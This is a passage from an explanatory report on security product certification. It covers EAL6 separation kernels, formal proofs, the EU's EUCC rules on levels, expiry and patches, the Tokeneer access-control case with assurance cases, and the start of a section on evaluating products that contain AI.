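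One laboratory found documentation errors in all 90 of its products. This result is similarly ambiguous, because the count does not separate a wrong menu name from a missing security instruction.

Janovsky and colleagues found that interface descriptions were less strongly correlated with lower vulnerability severity than version control was, which gives the complaint limited support. Records that developers use every day may be worth more than descriptions written for the evaluation laboratory, although a correlation cannot establish this.

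Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors often adopted the test methods and documentation from an evaluation for their own quality checks. The vendor then spreads the cost of the evaluation over products that no laboratory examines. This benefit is greatest in a vendor's first evaluation and is probably small by its tenth.

### Separation kernels at the top of the scale

A separation kernel divides a computer into compartments and controls what passes between them, so a program that handles secret messages can share a processor with one connected to the internet. The design takes GAO's point about modules to its extreme, because it puts the most important security function into a small piece of software that evaluators can examine closely.

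The Common Criteria describe EAL4 as the highest level that vendors are likely to find economical for an existing product line. They recommend EAL6 only where the assets are valuable enough to justify the additional cost. INTEGRITY-178B, an operating system from Green Hills Software for embedded computers, received an EAL6+ certificate in 2008.

Laboratory prices for ordinary products are a poor guide to the cost of such a certificate. Under the US rules that GAO described in 2006, the NSA had to test whatever part of an evaluation went beyond level 4. Government specialists therefore did some of the most difficult work, and a commercial laboratory's invoice would not show the full cost of the evaluation.

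A buyer still needs to read the security target of a certified separation kernel. The kernel relies on the processor to keep the compartments' memory apart. If the target assumes that the hardware works correctly and that nobody can reach it, even an EAL6 result gives no assurance against a faulty chip or an intruder who opens the case. These assumptions may suit a computer in a guarded building but not one in a vehicle that an enemy could capture.

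Laboratories have also examined some kernels more thoroughly than others. Huawei's HongMeng kernel has an EAL6+ certificate, and the French agency ANSSI certified ProvenCore, another small operating system, at EAL7 in 2019. By contrast, atsec's *IT Evaluation & Assessment* lists the L4Re Secure Separation Kernel at EAL4+ in April 2026.

### What a proof buys instead

The developers of seL4, another small kernel, instead used a computer to check a mathematical proof that the kernel's code does what its specification requires. seL4 has no Common Criteria certificate.

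Even at its highest levels, the standard requires developers to formally verify the specification but not the code that implements it, as Janovsky and colleagues note, citing a study by Beckert and others. The formal part of the evaluation can therefore miss errors that programmers introduce when they turn the design into code, leaving testers and code reviewers to find them.

| | EAL6 certificate | Machine-checked proof of the code |
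|---|---|---|
| Does the code match its specification? | Evaluators study the tests and the mapping between design and code, and may miss an error | Yes, in every case that the proof's assumptions allow |
| Does the specification suit the buyer? | The buyer compares the security target with the intended use | The buyer has to judge the specification |
| Has anyone attacked the finished product? | Yes | Not as part of the proof |
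| Has anyone checked the developer's site and procedures? | Yes | Not as part of the proof |
| Does it satisfy a rule that requires a certificate? | Yes, if the scheme and profile qualify | No |

The flaws in Infineon's chips show why the specification matters. Both the ROCA library and the EUCLEAK code could have been proved to give correct results, because the library's numbers were prime and the code's answers were right. A proof would have ruled out the flaws only if someone had thought to specify that the primes be sufficiently unpredictable and that the running time not depend on the secret.

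A proof is much better than a laboratory evaluation at catching ordinary programming mistakes. If a login function miscounts failed attempts under a rare combination of inputs, testers may never try that combination, but the proof cannot be completed until somebody corrects the code. The proof is also easier to check independently. An outsider with the proof, the code and the checking software can rerun the check, whereas repeating a laboratory's examination means paying another team of experts. The developer still has to repair the proof when the code changes, just as a certificate holder faces re-evaluation.

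For a small kernel that many products depend on, proving the code correct is probably a better use of extra money than writing more descriptions of it. The case is weaker for a large product that changes every month. A buyer who needs evidence about delivery, manuals or physical attacks has to pay for that separately.

### Attempts to reduce the cost

Several current proposals aim to reduce particular parts of the money, time and paperwork that evaluation takes. The 2026 ICCC programme included a report on BSI's scheme for *fixed-time certification*, which limits the duration of an evaluation in advance. This helps a vendor plan a release and gives both the vendor and the evaluators a reason to prepare properly. The risk is that evaluators run out of time on difficult products before they have tried all their ideas. A scheme could reduce this risk by reserving the method for simple products,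 or by stating on the certificate how many days the evaluators spent looking for vulnerabilities.

Another talk at the conference covered reusing evaluations of development sites. A company that makes ten products in one building gains little from ten inspections of the same doors and servers, so sharing one inspection saves money without obviously reducing assurance. But as in composite evaluation, one mistake in the shared result affects every product that relies on it. An inspection also becomes less informative as staff and equipment change.

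Another talk proposed using OSCAL, a machine-readable format for security documentation. Software could then check whether two documents give different version numbers, or whether every requirement has a matching test, though not whether the test is any good. These checks would remove some of the back-and-forth that Patel describes.

AI could also cut the cost of writing. One ICCC speaker discussed using language models that run on a company's own computers, which suits vendors that do not want to send confidential designs elsewhere. It makes little difference whether a person or an AI system writes a proof, since the checking software applies the same rules to both. People still have to decide whether the specification describes what they need.

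Documents need more care, because an AI system can easily generate them from the source code. Its description of the switch's interfaces would probably list the forgotten diagnostic port as if it were intended, so an evaluator who compared the description with the device would find no discrepancy. For the comparison to remain useful, the vendor's engineers would have to write down which interfaces they intended before the AI system described the ones that exist.

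## The European scheme EUCC: attacker-based levels, expiry and patching

An evaluation can take a year or more, and the vendor may release a new version of the product a week after it ends. The European Union has rules for this situation in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), the law that sets out the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC). The scheme grades products by the attacker they must resist and prescribes what must happen when a certified product changes or someone finds a flaw in it.

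### What EUCC replaced and who issues certificates

European countries used to run their own Common Criteria schemes and recognise one another's certificates through the SOGIS agreement. According to the *EUCC Certification Scheme* page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 17 member states used the agreement. The EUCC regulation entered into force on 27 February 2024 and applied in full a year later, when national schemes for the same products lost their effect. Evaluations already begun under a national scheme had until 27 February 2026 to finish.

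EUCC is voluntary, but vendors may not assess their own products. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. For certificates at the higher of EUCC's two levels, a national authority must first authorise both organisations, after interviews and at least one pilot project. Peers must also assess the certification body at least every five years.

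Certification bodies can be private companies. ENISA reports that one in Spain has issued a certificate at the lower level, and *One year of EUCC*, by the laboratory company atsec, mentions that atsec's own certification body has started several projects. A vendor may therefore be able to choose its reviewer as well as its laboratory. The commercial pressure that Anderson and Fuloria described for laboratories could then affect reviewers too, though nobody has yet shown that private reviewers are more lenient. Accreditation and official monitoring apply at both levels, but the regulation requires peer assessment only at the upper level.

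### Levels based on the attacker

The two levels are called "substantial" and "high". A product's level depends on its AVA_VAN step, which combines the depth of the search for flaws with the strength of the attacker. The table's last column shows which older assurance levels include the same step.

| EUCC level | AVA_VAN step | Attacker the product must resist | Assurance levels with this step |
|---|---|---|---|
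| Substantial | 1 | Basic | EAL1 |
| Substantial | 2 | Basic | EAL2, EAL3 |
| High | 3 | Enhanced-Basic | EAL4 |
| High | 4 | Moderate | EAL5 |
| High | 5 | High | EAL6, EAL7 |

This corrects one fault of the old scale. Products at EAL2 and EAL3 have to resist the same attacker, and both are now "substantial".

The regulation also normally limits steps 4 and 5 to smart cards and similar devices, hardware with a protective casing such as payment terminals, and products covered by certain listed protection profiles. Specialists in these areas have already agreed how to test resistance to strong attackers. For any other product, the national authority has to approve the evaluation method as an exception.

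Buyers can still misread "high", because the level begins at resistance to attackers with Enhanced-Basic attack potential. A switch with a flaw that scores 14 points on the attack-potential scale could pass at AVA_VAN step 3 and receive a "high" certificate. The official label shows the AVA_VAN step next to the level, but a buyer has to know what the step means.

An attacker-based label also does not show what the vendor claimed. The medical practice's server designed for an isolated network would now be rated "high", while its server with protected remote access would be rated only "substantial".

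The certification report is more useful here. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), requires it to describe any threats relevant to potential users that the evaluated functions do not counter. For the first server, the report could state that the evaluation found no protection for doctors' connections from home. ENISA must now also publish the security target of every certified product.

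### Choosing between the fix and the certificate

Zorz (2026) interviewed Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher in the Masaryk University group that builds sec-certs, for *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*. Bakhtina said certification documents stop helping buyers because they describe the product at one moment in the past. A buyer cannot learn from them what people have since discovered or changed, or even whether the certificate is still active.

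Suppose a ministry runs certified switches with software version 4.2. A researcher publishes a flaw that lets outsiders change the settings, and a week later the vendor releases version 4.3 to fix it. The ministry can keep the certified version, which still has the flaw, or install the new one, which takes the switches out of the evaluated configuration and may break a rule that requires certified products.

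Even then the certificate gives the ministry little assurance. Staying on version 4.2 violates the network device profile's assumption of regular updates. Installing the fix is almost always safer, because attackers know about the old flaw, while a new flaw in version 4.3 is only a possibility.

The vendor has a similar problem, because to obtain an EUCC certificate it must promise that the products it sells as certified are "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory examined. Without some further arrangement, it would have to keep selling version 4.2 or sell version 4.3 without advertising the certificate.

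### Expiry and monitoring

An EUCC certificate may last no more than five years unless the national authority approves a longer period. The certification body is supposed to consider the product's characteristics when setting the period. In practice the maximum seems to be the default, since the first 20 certificates in sec-certs' *EUCC* list all run for exactly five years, whether they cover a chip or a network switch. NIAP's certificates typically last two years.

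Several organisations have to watch the product in the meantime. The vendor must follow reports of vulnerabilities in the product and in the components it is known to depend on, and must give outsiders a way to report flaws. The certification body monitors the products it has certified. National authorities have to check at least 4% of certificates each year, choosing them by risk.

Because attacks improve, the regulation also provides for re-assessing products that have not changed. The same laboratory does this, focusing on vulnerability analysis and reusing every earlier result that still applies. This saves money, but it continues a practice that may have helped the EUCLEAK flaw survive. A different laboratory would cost more but would be more likely to question an old judgement.

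### What happens when somebody finds a flaw

The vendor does most of the work:

1. It records the suspected flaw and analyses the effect on the certified product. If other certified products are built on this one and could be affected, it informs the holders of their certificates.
2. Where the method applies, it calculates the attack potential and takes the certificate's AVA_VAN step into account.
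3. If the flaw probably means that the product no longer conforms to its certificate, the vendor sends a report to the certification body or the national authority without undue delay.
4. If only an attacker stronger than the expected one could exploit the flaw, the certificate stands and the vendor keeps the flaw under observation. If a weaker attacker could exploit it, the vendor must propose a remedy, and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no remedy exists, the certification body withdraws the certificate.

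Under EUCC, Infineon would have had to warn the holders of certificates for cards built on any of its affected chips, which could have alerted Estonia to ROCA sooner. Certification bodies must also give the national authority any information they have about the implications for other certified products, and that authority shares it with its counterparts and ENISA.

The vendor calculates the score, which is the weak point. For a switch certified at step 2, an attack that scores 9 points requires a repair, while one that scores 10 does not affect the certificate. A vendor that estimates five weeks for an attack instead of four can gain enough points to avoid the repair. The certification body can ask for information about any potential flaw, but it automatically receives a full report only if the vendor's analysis finds a problem.

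The regulation also sets no fixed deadline for the analysis or the repair. The time allowed depends on how serious and exploitable the flaw is. That is reasonable for a scheme that covers both software and chips, but it leaves the ministry with no date by which to expect version 4.3.

The duty to publish is also narrow. When a certificate is withdrawn, the vendor must register the product's already publicly known and repaired vulnerabilities in a public database. A buyer would not learn from these entries about a residual flaw known only to the vendor and the laboratory.

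### Minor changes, major changes and patches

Under the 2025 amendment, a change is *minor* if it does not adversely affect the certificate's assurance, and *major* if it may do so. For a minor change, the vendor submits an analysis, the certification body confirms it and adds a maintenance report, and the certificate continues. A major change requires a re-evaluation and a new certificate, although the laboratory can reuse results that still apply. Several minor changes can together count as a major one. ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) give examples to help vendors tell the two apart.

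The distinction is older than EUCC. The European Commission based its definitions on texts from SOGIS and the international recognition arrangement. EUCC puts these practices and the duties to monitor and analyse flaws in a binding regulation.

The amendment gives the repair of an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. This is reasonable, because such a repair alters security code and can introduce new mistakes. But the repair that customers need most urgently then has to go through a re-evaluation, while a vendor can quickly make a minor change, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a menu.

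EUCC addresses this through *patch management*. A vendor can have its procedure for developing and installing patches evaluated along with the product. The laboratory checks that the update mechanism works and is built as described, and that changes to the separated parts of the product cannot affect the security of the evaluated part. The vendor can then release some patches before anyone outside the company has examined them.

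| Patch | What the vendor does within five working days | Can it release the patch immediately under the certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only functions outside the target of evaluation | Reports it to the certification body | Yes, and the certificate does not change |
| Makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance | Sends it to the laboratory for review | Yes, and the certification body then decides how to update the certificate |
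| Repairs a confirmed flaw with critical effects on security | Sends it to the laboratory for re-evaluation | Yes, while the re-evaluation is under way |
| Makes a major change to repair a newly found flaw without critical effects | Nothing; the ordinary review applies | No |

If the flaw in the ministry's switches is critical and the vendor's patch procedure was part of the certification, the ministry can install version 4.3 immediately and stay within the scheme. But its evidence is different until the re-evaluation ends, because the laboratory has examined how the vendor produces and delivers patches, not the code in this one. As with Cisco's signed updates, a sound delivery mechanism can still install a faulty patch.

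The scheme handles medium-severity flaws worst. An outsider might be able to exploit one with little effort, but the repair has to wait for the ordinary review unless the flaw's effects are critical. The regulation does not define "critical", so vendors have some room to argue for the faster route, which would often benefit customers.

### Suspension and withdrawal

A certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days while the vendor deals with a problem, and the national authority can extend the suspension to a total of one year. The vendor must stop promoting the product as certified, tell its customers and publish the reasons, except for details that would create a security risk. The certificate formally remains valid during the suspension, which could confuse a buyer whose purchasing rules mention only validity.

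For failures other than vulnerabilities, such as selling a product that differs from the certified one, the vendor has at most 30 days to propose a remedy. If it does not, the certification body suspends or withdraws the certificate.

These rules are a clear improvement on NIAP's slow handling of the Ivanti listings. ENISA must show whether each certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired, and the label includes a QR code linking to similar information. This answers Bakhtina's complaint that buyers cannot tell from the document whether a certificate is active.

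If a chip has a flaw like EUCLEAK and nobody can update it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. New buyers will then know to avoid the chip, but cards already in use remain as vulnerable as before.

### The first certificates

France's cybersecurity agency issued the first two certificates six weeks after the scheme began, one of them for a smart card used in lorry tachographs, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*. Germany, the Netherlands and Spain later issued certificates too. In 2026 the register in ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* reached 99 entries. Almost all of the first fifty cover chips, smart cards and the software that runs on them. The exceptions include Cisco switches, Huawei routers, a gateway for smart electricity meters and the L4Re separation kernel.

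The scheme has therefore mostly certified products that rarely change after they leave the factory. Its patching rules matter most for network equipment and other software, which have received few certificates so far. An abstract for ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026) called 2026 the first opportunity to assess EUCC's impact. The time between the discovery of a flaw and the release of a certified fix would be a better test of the patching rules than the number of certificates, which measures only how many vendors have joined.

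Industry's loudest complaint is that the EU is slow to create schemes. The Cybersecurity Act, which provides for them, dates from April 2019, and the first EUCC certificates came six years later. An ENISA presentation by Malatras (2025) still described a separate scheme for cloud services as "close to delivery". DIGITALEUROPE's *Updating the EU cybersecurity framework* (2025) asked for faster development and clearer governance. The trade association also wanted certification to remain voluntary in most cases, and to count as evidence under other EU laws so that companies avoid duplicate assessments. Its members have a financial interest, since they would pay for those assessments, but the dates support the complaint about speed.

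### The Cyber Resilience Act and the proposed revision

One of those other laws is the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets compulsory security requirements for digital products sold in the EU. Its vulnerability-reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), and the remaining obligations follow in December 2027. Products that the Act classes as important or critical face stricter assessment or compulsory third-party certification. TÜV Rheinland's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* states that the class depends on a product's core functionality. NIAP adopted the same idea after the Ivanti case.

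If an EUCC certificate counts as proof of compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, many more vendors will have a reason to seek one. ENISA has proposed a way for certification to cover the Act's requirements and has invited companies to join pilot evaluations. But the Act applies to the whole product on sale, while a certificate may cover only part of it, such as a switch's management functions. Vendors may be able to rely on European standards instead. The first standard supporting the Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

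In January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) accompanies the proposal, which also covers supply-chain security. Viou (2026), of the vendor Fortinet, writes in *EUCC* that the aim is to speed up the adoption and maintenance of schemes and to make certification a practical way to simplify compliance. Faster rule-making would address DIGITALEUROPE's complaint but would not shorten the wait for a laboratory to re-evaluate version 4.3.

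### Weekly releases and cloud services

A company that releases software every week will produce about 260 versions during a five-year certificate. Even if a re-evaluation took only a month, the company would have released about four newer versions by the time the laboratory finished. The faster routes for patches help only partly, because a new feature doesn't repair a critical flaw and usually isn't a minor change that could have been agreed in advance. The deadline of five working days for submitting a patch would also fall at about the time of the next release.

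The vendor can put a small, stable security core inside the target of evaluation and leave everything that changes weekly outside it. This works if the core can protect itself from the rest, as a separation kernel is designed to do. If the login system or the code that handles customers' data also changes every week, the certificate will cover less and less of what customers depend on.

Another option is to rerun the laboratory's tests automatically on each release. For example, the check that a switch rejects altered updates could run every night. This would usefully show that a new version still passes the old tests, but it would not replace the search for flaws that nobody has thought to test for.

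The customer of a cloud service cannot decide when to install a new version, as the ministry could with version 4.3. The provider changes the software for all its customers at once, and may run more than one version at a time. The customer has no copy to compare with the certified one. The provider also controls the premises, staff and network, which would count as the operational environment in a product evaluation, so the customer cannot check the assumptions about them either.

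An evaluator can instead examine who can change the software, which tests a release must pass, and how quickly the provider can reverse a mistake. This provides evidence about how the provider usually works, but a customer who needs to know whether this morning's version keeps its data separate from other customers' data would still need evidence about that version.

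## Tokeneer: a security target beside an explicit assurance case

Buyers normally cannot read the detailed evidence behind a security evaluation. The Tokeneer ID Station, which controls the door to a secured room, is an exception. Its project archive, including the security target, specifications, proofs and code, became public in 2008. Researchers have since rewritten part of this material as an explicit argument, which readers can compare with the original.

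### What Praxis built

The NSA had developed the original Tokeneer system to study smart cards and fingerprint checks. It then asked Praxis High Integrity Systems, a British software company, to rebuild the station at the door. The agency wanted to find out whether development to EAL5 standards was affordable.

To enter, a person puts a smart card, called a token, into a reader beside the door. The station checks three certificates on the card, which cover the holder's identity, clearance and fingerprint. It then compares the holder's fingerprint with the stored one. If they match, the station writes a short-lived authorisation certificate to the card and unlocks the door once the holder has removed the card. A holder who returns while that certificate is valid can skip the fingerprint check. The NSA added this shortcut partway through the design to test how well Praxis's process accommodated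 a change.

Praxis wrote the specification and design in Z, a mathematical notation, and the core program in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language whose tools can prove properties of the code. The figures below come from *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006), whose authors include two NSA employees.

| Measure | Result |
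|---|---|
| Core program | 9,939 lines of code, plus 16,564 lines of annotations and comments |
| Supporting software, written without formal methods | 3,697 lines |
| Specification | About 100 pages |
| Total effort | 260 person-days, by three people working part-time |
| Productivity | 38 lines a day overall, 203 while coding |

At an assumed $1,000 per person-day, the whole development would have cost $260,000, about as much as the usual estimate for an evaluation alone. But the 260 days do not include all the work. System testing took only 4% of the effort, compared with about 25% on Praxis's other projects, because the American consultancy SPRE did much of it. SPRE also wrote the protection profile and the software that simulated the door and the card reader. The project also did not estimate the cost of training evaluators to read Z and SPARK. It is therefore good evidence that an expert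 team can develop a small program to this standard cheaply, but much weaker evidence about the cost of certifying one.

Tokeneer was a demonstration, not a certified product. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) states that it achieved EAL5 after an independent assessment. This is true only of the development work within the agreed scope, which excluded delivery and operational support. Barnes and colleagues explain that, on a limited budget, they did not carry out all the detailed evaluation the highest levels would require.

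### The defects found later

SPRE simulated a year of use and found two omissions from the user manual but no failures in the core program. Praxis therefore reported zero defects. Outsiders found defects after the release. Barnes (2011), in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods*, counts five in the core, about one per 2,000 lines. *Tokeneer*, the project page of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, gives four.

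According to Barnes, two of the five were harmless and three were potential insecurities. Newer tools on their strictest settings would have caught one of the three. Proving the remaining security properties would have caught another, and checking which parts of the code the tests had reached could have revealed the last. The project's own accounts conflict on whether anyone did that check. *Industrial case study* (Croxford, 2006), a Praxis presentation, reports that tests covered 100% of statements and branches, but Barnes implies that the project did not collect such figures.

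A low bug count can also mean that few people looked. *Bursting the formal methods bubble* (Jones, 2017) suggested that few bugs had surfaced because hardly anyone used the software in earnest. In *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, Spinellis (2008) opened one of the largest source files and within an hour found what looked like a logic error. The program keeps a flag for audit log faults. Successfully deleting a log file clears the flag, even if an earlier fault had set it, and a failed deletion does not set it. Spinellis asked to be proved wrong, but the doubt is relevant because one of Tokeneer's six main security requirements is that no audit data is lost without an alarm.

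The supporting software gives better evidence that the method worked. The same engineers wrote it without formal methods, and Barnes reports that a later review found the most significant errors there. The comparison is not controlled, since the supporting software did a different job.

### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is an explicit argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Safety engineers have long written such cases, and several international standards recommend them. The table shows the basic parts of an assurance case, using Tokeneer's door as the example.

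| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that the case is meant to establish | The door unlocks only for an authorised person |
| Argument | The reason why other claims or evidence support the claim | Only two operations can unlock the door, and each one follows a check |
| Evidence | Something a reader can inspect | A proof, a test record or the minutes of a review |
| Context | The definitions, versions and assumptions under which the claim holds | "Authorised" means holding a card with valid certificates |
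| Defeater | A reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step between them | A thief might use somebody else's card |

Authors often draw the argument as a diagram. In the Goal Structuring Notation, rectangles are claims, parallelograms are the strategies for arguing from one claim to another, and circles are evidence. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from the Object Management Group, provides a common format for this and other notations. Authors can use it to mark a claim as assumed, needing support or defeated, and to attach counter-evidence. They can also argue about the links between claims, because a true premise may not support the conclusion drawn from it.

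### What Foster and colleagues proved

Foster and colleagues combined SACM with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used the combination to build an assurance case for Tokeneer. They worked from the station's six security requirements.

| Requirement, in brief | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. The latch is unlocked only for a user with valid credentials or on a guard's command | Proved |
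| 2. The station unlocks the door only close to the user's permitted hours | Not proved |
| 3. An alarm sounds whenever the door is insecure | Proved |
| 4. No audit data is lost without an alarm | Left for later |
| 5. Certain audit records always follow certain others | Left for later |
| 6. Settings change, and data goes to the floppy disk, only while an administrator is logged on | Proved |

The proof of the first requirement went as follows:

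1. They rewrote the operations in Praxis's specification as commands, each with the conditions under which it can run and the changes it makes. The whole model has 60 variables and 38 main operations.
2. They proved that the operations for entry and administration preserve a set of *invariants*, statements that remain true whatever the station does. According to one invariant, whenever the station is waiting for a successful user to remove the card, it has already accepted a fingerprint or an authorisation certificate.
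3. They calculated the *weakest precondition* for unlocking, which is the least that must be true beforehand to guarantee that an operation leaves the latch unlocked. Starting from a locked latch, there are two possibilities: a user removes the card after a successful check, or an administrator gives the command to override the lock.
4. They combined these conditions with the invariants. In the first case the user must have passed the check. In the second the administrator must be a guard, because no other role can give that command.

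In outline, the result is:

latch locked before ∧ latch unlocked after ∧ invariants ⇒ valid user ∨ guard

Praxis had argued for the same requirement semi-formally, and its specification lacked the invariant in step 2. Its engineers knowingly left out some invariants because adding them would take a long time and "add little to the assurance of correctness". They also noted that higher assurance levels would require more formal proofs. Foster and colleagues agree that the omission did not make the specification wrong.

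The attempt to prove the second requirement exposed a more serious problem. In Praxis's formal version, the station's internal clock stands still during the operation, so a proof would have shown nothing about what happens as time passes. A correct proof would have to include the separate operation that reads the clock, and Foster and colleagues did not attempt one.

### What stayed informal

Isabelle can check that a proof establishes a formula, but a person has to judge whether the formula means the same as the English requirement. In their assurance case for the first requirement, Foster and colleagues mark the claim that the two match as "assumed", to be settled by review elsewhere.

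The review would have to judge whether the formulas adequately capture the written requirements. Read literally, the first requirement obliges the station to "possess" a card whenever the latch is unlocked, yet users have to take their cards out before the latch opens. The formal version avoids this problem by covering only the moment of unlocking and relying on the station's record of the last card. The formula for the third requirement demands an alarm only if the latch is locked, the door is open and a time limit has passed, so the door can stand open for a while without an alarm. The formula for the sixth covers the case where no administrator's card is present, but not the case where a card is in the reader and its owner has not yet logged on. Each choice may be sensible, but a buyer who reads only that the requirements were "proved" would not know about these choices.

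The link between the model and the real station was also informal, since Foster and colleagues proved properties of a specification rather than of the 9,939 lines of code.

Machine-checking also does not make the argument sound. Isabelle confirms that every item an author cites exists and has the right type, so nobody can cite a proof that is missing or that a later change has broken. This helps when many people edit a large case. But in the code for the first requirement, Foster and colleagues enter the general claim as the premise and the proved formula as the conclusion, the reverse of their own diagram. Isabelle accepted this because an inference may connect any two claims. The slip does not affect the proof, and a human reader can easily see what they meant, but it shows that the check covers little of the reasoning.

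### One claim in both forms

The table compares the usual content of a security target with the published case for the first requirement. The threat is an example of how a target's author might word one.

| What a reader might ask | Security target | Foster and colleagues' case |
|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | A threat: somebody without permission enters the room | Not covered; the case starts from the requirement |
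| What must the station do? | The requirement, in English | The requirement in English and as a formula |
| What does the claim take for granted? | Assumptions about people, premises and other systems | The formula is a valid version of the requirement |
| How does the requirement relate to the danger? | A tracing table and a short rationale | Not covered |
| What is the evidence? | The EAL5 package, which applies to all the requirements alike | One named proof, with its author, tool and dates |
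| Why is that evidence enough? | A general reason for choosing EAL5 | "Argument by formalisation": the formula is valid, the invariants hold and the formula is proved |
| What would undermine the claim? | Not stated | Not stated |
| How confident should a reader be? | One level for the whole product | Not stated |

A security target therefore contains much of an assurance case. It has claims, context and a tracing from threats to requirements, whereas Foster and colleagues' case has no threats. The target mainly lacks the connection between a particular claim and the evidence for it. A buyer cannot learn from an EAL5 rating why a certain proof or test should settle whether the door opens for the wrong person.

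Neither form covers the last two questions in the table. An author can record both answers in SACM, as counter-evidence and as a statement of confidence attached to a claim, but Foster and colleagues use neither feature here. A laboratory's vulnerability analysis searches for defeaters, but buyers do not see most of what it finds.

### Adding the missing doubts

A fuller case for Tokeneer's door could include the following defeaters.

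| Step in the argument | Reason to doubt it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is enough to keep intruders out | A thief could enter with a stolen card, without a fingerprint, while its authorisation certificate is valid. An intruder could also follow an authorised user through the door | A very short validity period; a guard; a second check inside the door |
| The formula matches the requirement | The case assumes this | A recorded review by people who know the building and people who can read the formula |
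| The code matches the specification | Praxis proved only a sample of the steps from specification to design and only some security properties of the code. Outsiders later found three potential insecurities | The remaining proofs, and more tests |
| The equipment works as the specification assumes | The project simulated the fingerprint and encryption components | Tests with real devices |

Using the stolen card would not violate the first requirement, because a valid authorisation certificate is one of the credentials it accepts. Tokeneer's requirements address this danger by assuming that everyone who reaches the door has passed a clearance procedure and will not deliberately attack the station, because the room is inside a high-security area. A security target lists such an assumption in a separate chapter, where a reader may not connect it with the fingerprint shortcut. An assurance case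 can include it beside the claim that depends on it.

Writing the steps out also shows where more evidence would help most. Suppose a reader is 99.9% sure of the proof, 95% sure that the formula matches the requirement, 90% sure that the code matches the specification and 95% sure of the equipment. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%. Making the proof perfect would raise this by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while raising confidence in the code from 90% to 99% would raise it to about 89%. These percentages are invented, and real doubts are seldom independent, so a certificate should not state such a total. The calculation is still a reason to work on the code next rather than the proof.

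AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018) describes how the company moved Tokeneer to a newer version of SPARK and reduced the unproved checks from 234 to 39. An engineer justified each of the remaining 39 by hand. AdaCore then planted four flaws in the program, including a back door and an information leak, and its tools detected all of them. Since AdaCore chose the flaws itself, the test shows that the tools can find such flaws but does not measure how often they find unknown ones.

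### Do assurance cases work?

Before Foster and colleagues' work, Ankrum and Kromholz had redrawn three standards, including the Common Criteria, in assurance-case notation in *Structured Assurance Cases* (2005). They observed that such frameworks describe the required documents in detail but leave the hard part, arguing that the system is secure, to developers and reviewers. Goodenough, Lipson and Weinstock explained how to write an assurance case for security in *Arguing Security*. These works show that the translation is possible, but not that anyone makes better decisions with the result.

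That evidence is still scarce. Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato reviewed 51 papers on the subject in *Security assurance cases* (2021). Many of the papers explain why such cases matter, but the reviewers found too little practical help for people who write and maintain them, and too little validation of the proposed methods.

Tokeneer doesn't fill this gap. Foster and colleagues found the missing invariants and the stationary clock because they tried to complete formal proofs, which they could have done without an assurance case. Researchers could test directly whether an assurance case helps evaluators find flaws. They could plant flaws in a product's design and evidence, give one group of evaluators a security target and another group an assurance case with the same facts, and count the flaws each group finds. They should also record the time each group takes, because an assurance case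 that reveals one more flaw but doubles the work may not be worth writing.

The form also does not ensure that an author argues for the right claim. The top claim in a sample model of Tokeneer in Eclipse, an open-source software project, is that the development process can show compliance with EAL5. An author could fully support that claim without showing whether Tokeneer keeps intruders out.

### The case for fixed criteria

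The Eclipse model and Foster and colleagues' case are both about Tokeneer, but a buyer could hardly compare them, because the first concerns a process and the second a latch. A ministry choosing between five door systems would have the same problem if every vendor wrote its own argument. Exact conformance to a shared protection profile prevents this.

Fixed criteria also make results easier to repeat, because two laboratories that run the same prescribed test should reach the same verdict. Experts may well disagree about whether an argument is convincing, and a vendor could look for one who is easier to convince.

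Another danger is that an assurance case can be written to persuade. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that assurance cases can suffer from logical fallacies and inadequate evidence, and that critics find the guidance on the notations ambiguous. An author working for the vendor wants the conclusion to be true and decides which doubts to mention. For Tokeneer, such an author could write at length about the proof and leave out the simulated fingerprint reader. A prescribed test with a real finger would not depend on what the author chose to disclose.

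These are strong reasons to keep fixed tests, but they do not justify leaving out the reasoning. The network device profile could replace its three sentences on malicious updates with a proper argument that lists the stolen signing key and the old, vulnerable release as defeaters. Every vendor would still face the same tests, and a buyer could see which doubts those tests leave open. Because all vendors would share one argument, no single vendor could slant it towards its own product, although the industry as a whole might still prefer to leave out a doubt that is expensive to resolve. An outside reviewer paid to look for missing defeaters would reduce that risk.

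## Proposals to evaluate products that contain AI

Praxis could specify everything the Tokeneer station was supposed to do in about 100 pages. Nobody can write such a specification for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because its developers train it on examples instead of programming its responses. Vendors are still adding learned models to products that need certificates, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups worked on ways to evaluate these products.

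### Why learned behaviour does not fit the tests

Functional requirements work best as lists. A switch's security target lists the encryption options it supports, and evaluators test each one. Patel points out that a learned component has no such list. People discover its typical failures, such as misreading a subtly altered image, but cannot specify them in advance. Its version also changes whenever the developer adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine its responses, so a test result may not hold for the next release.

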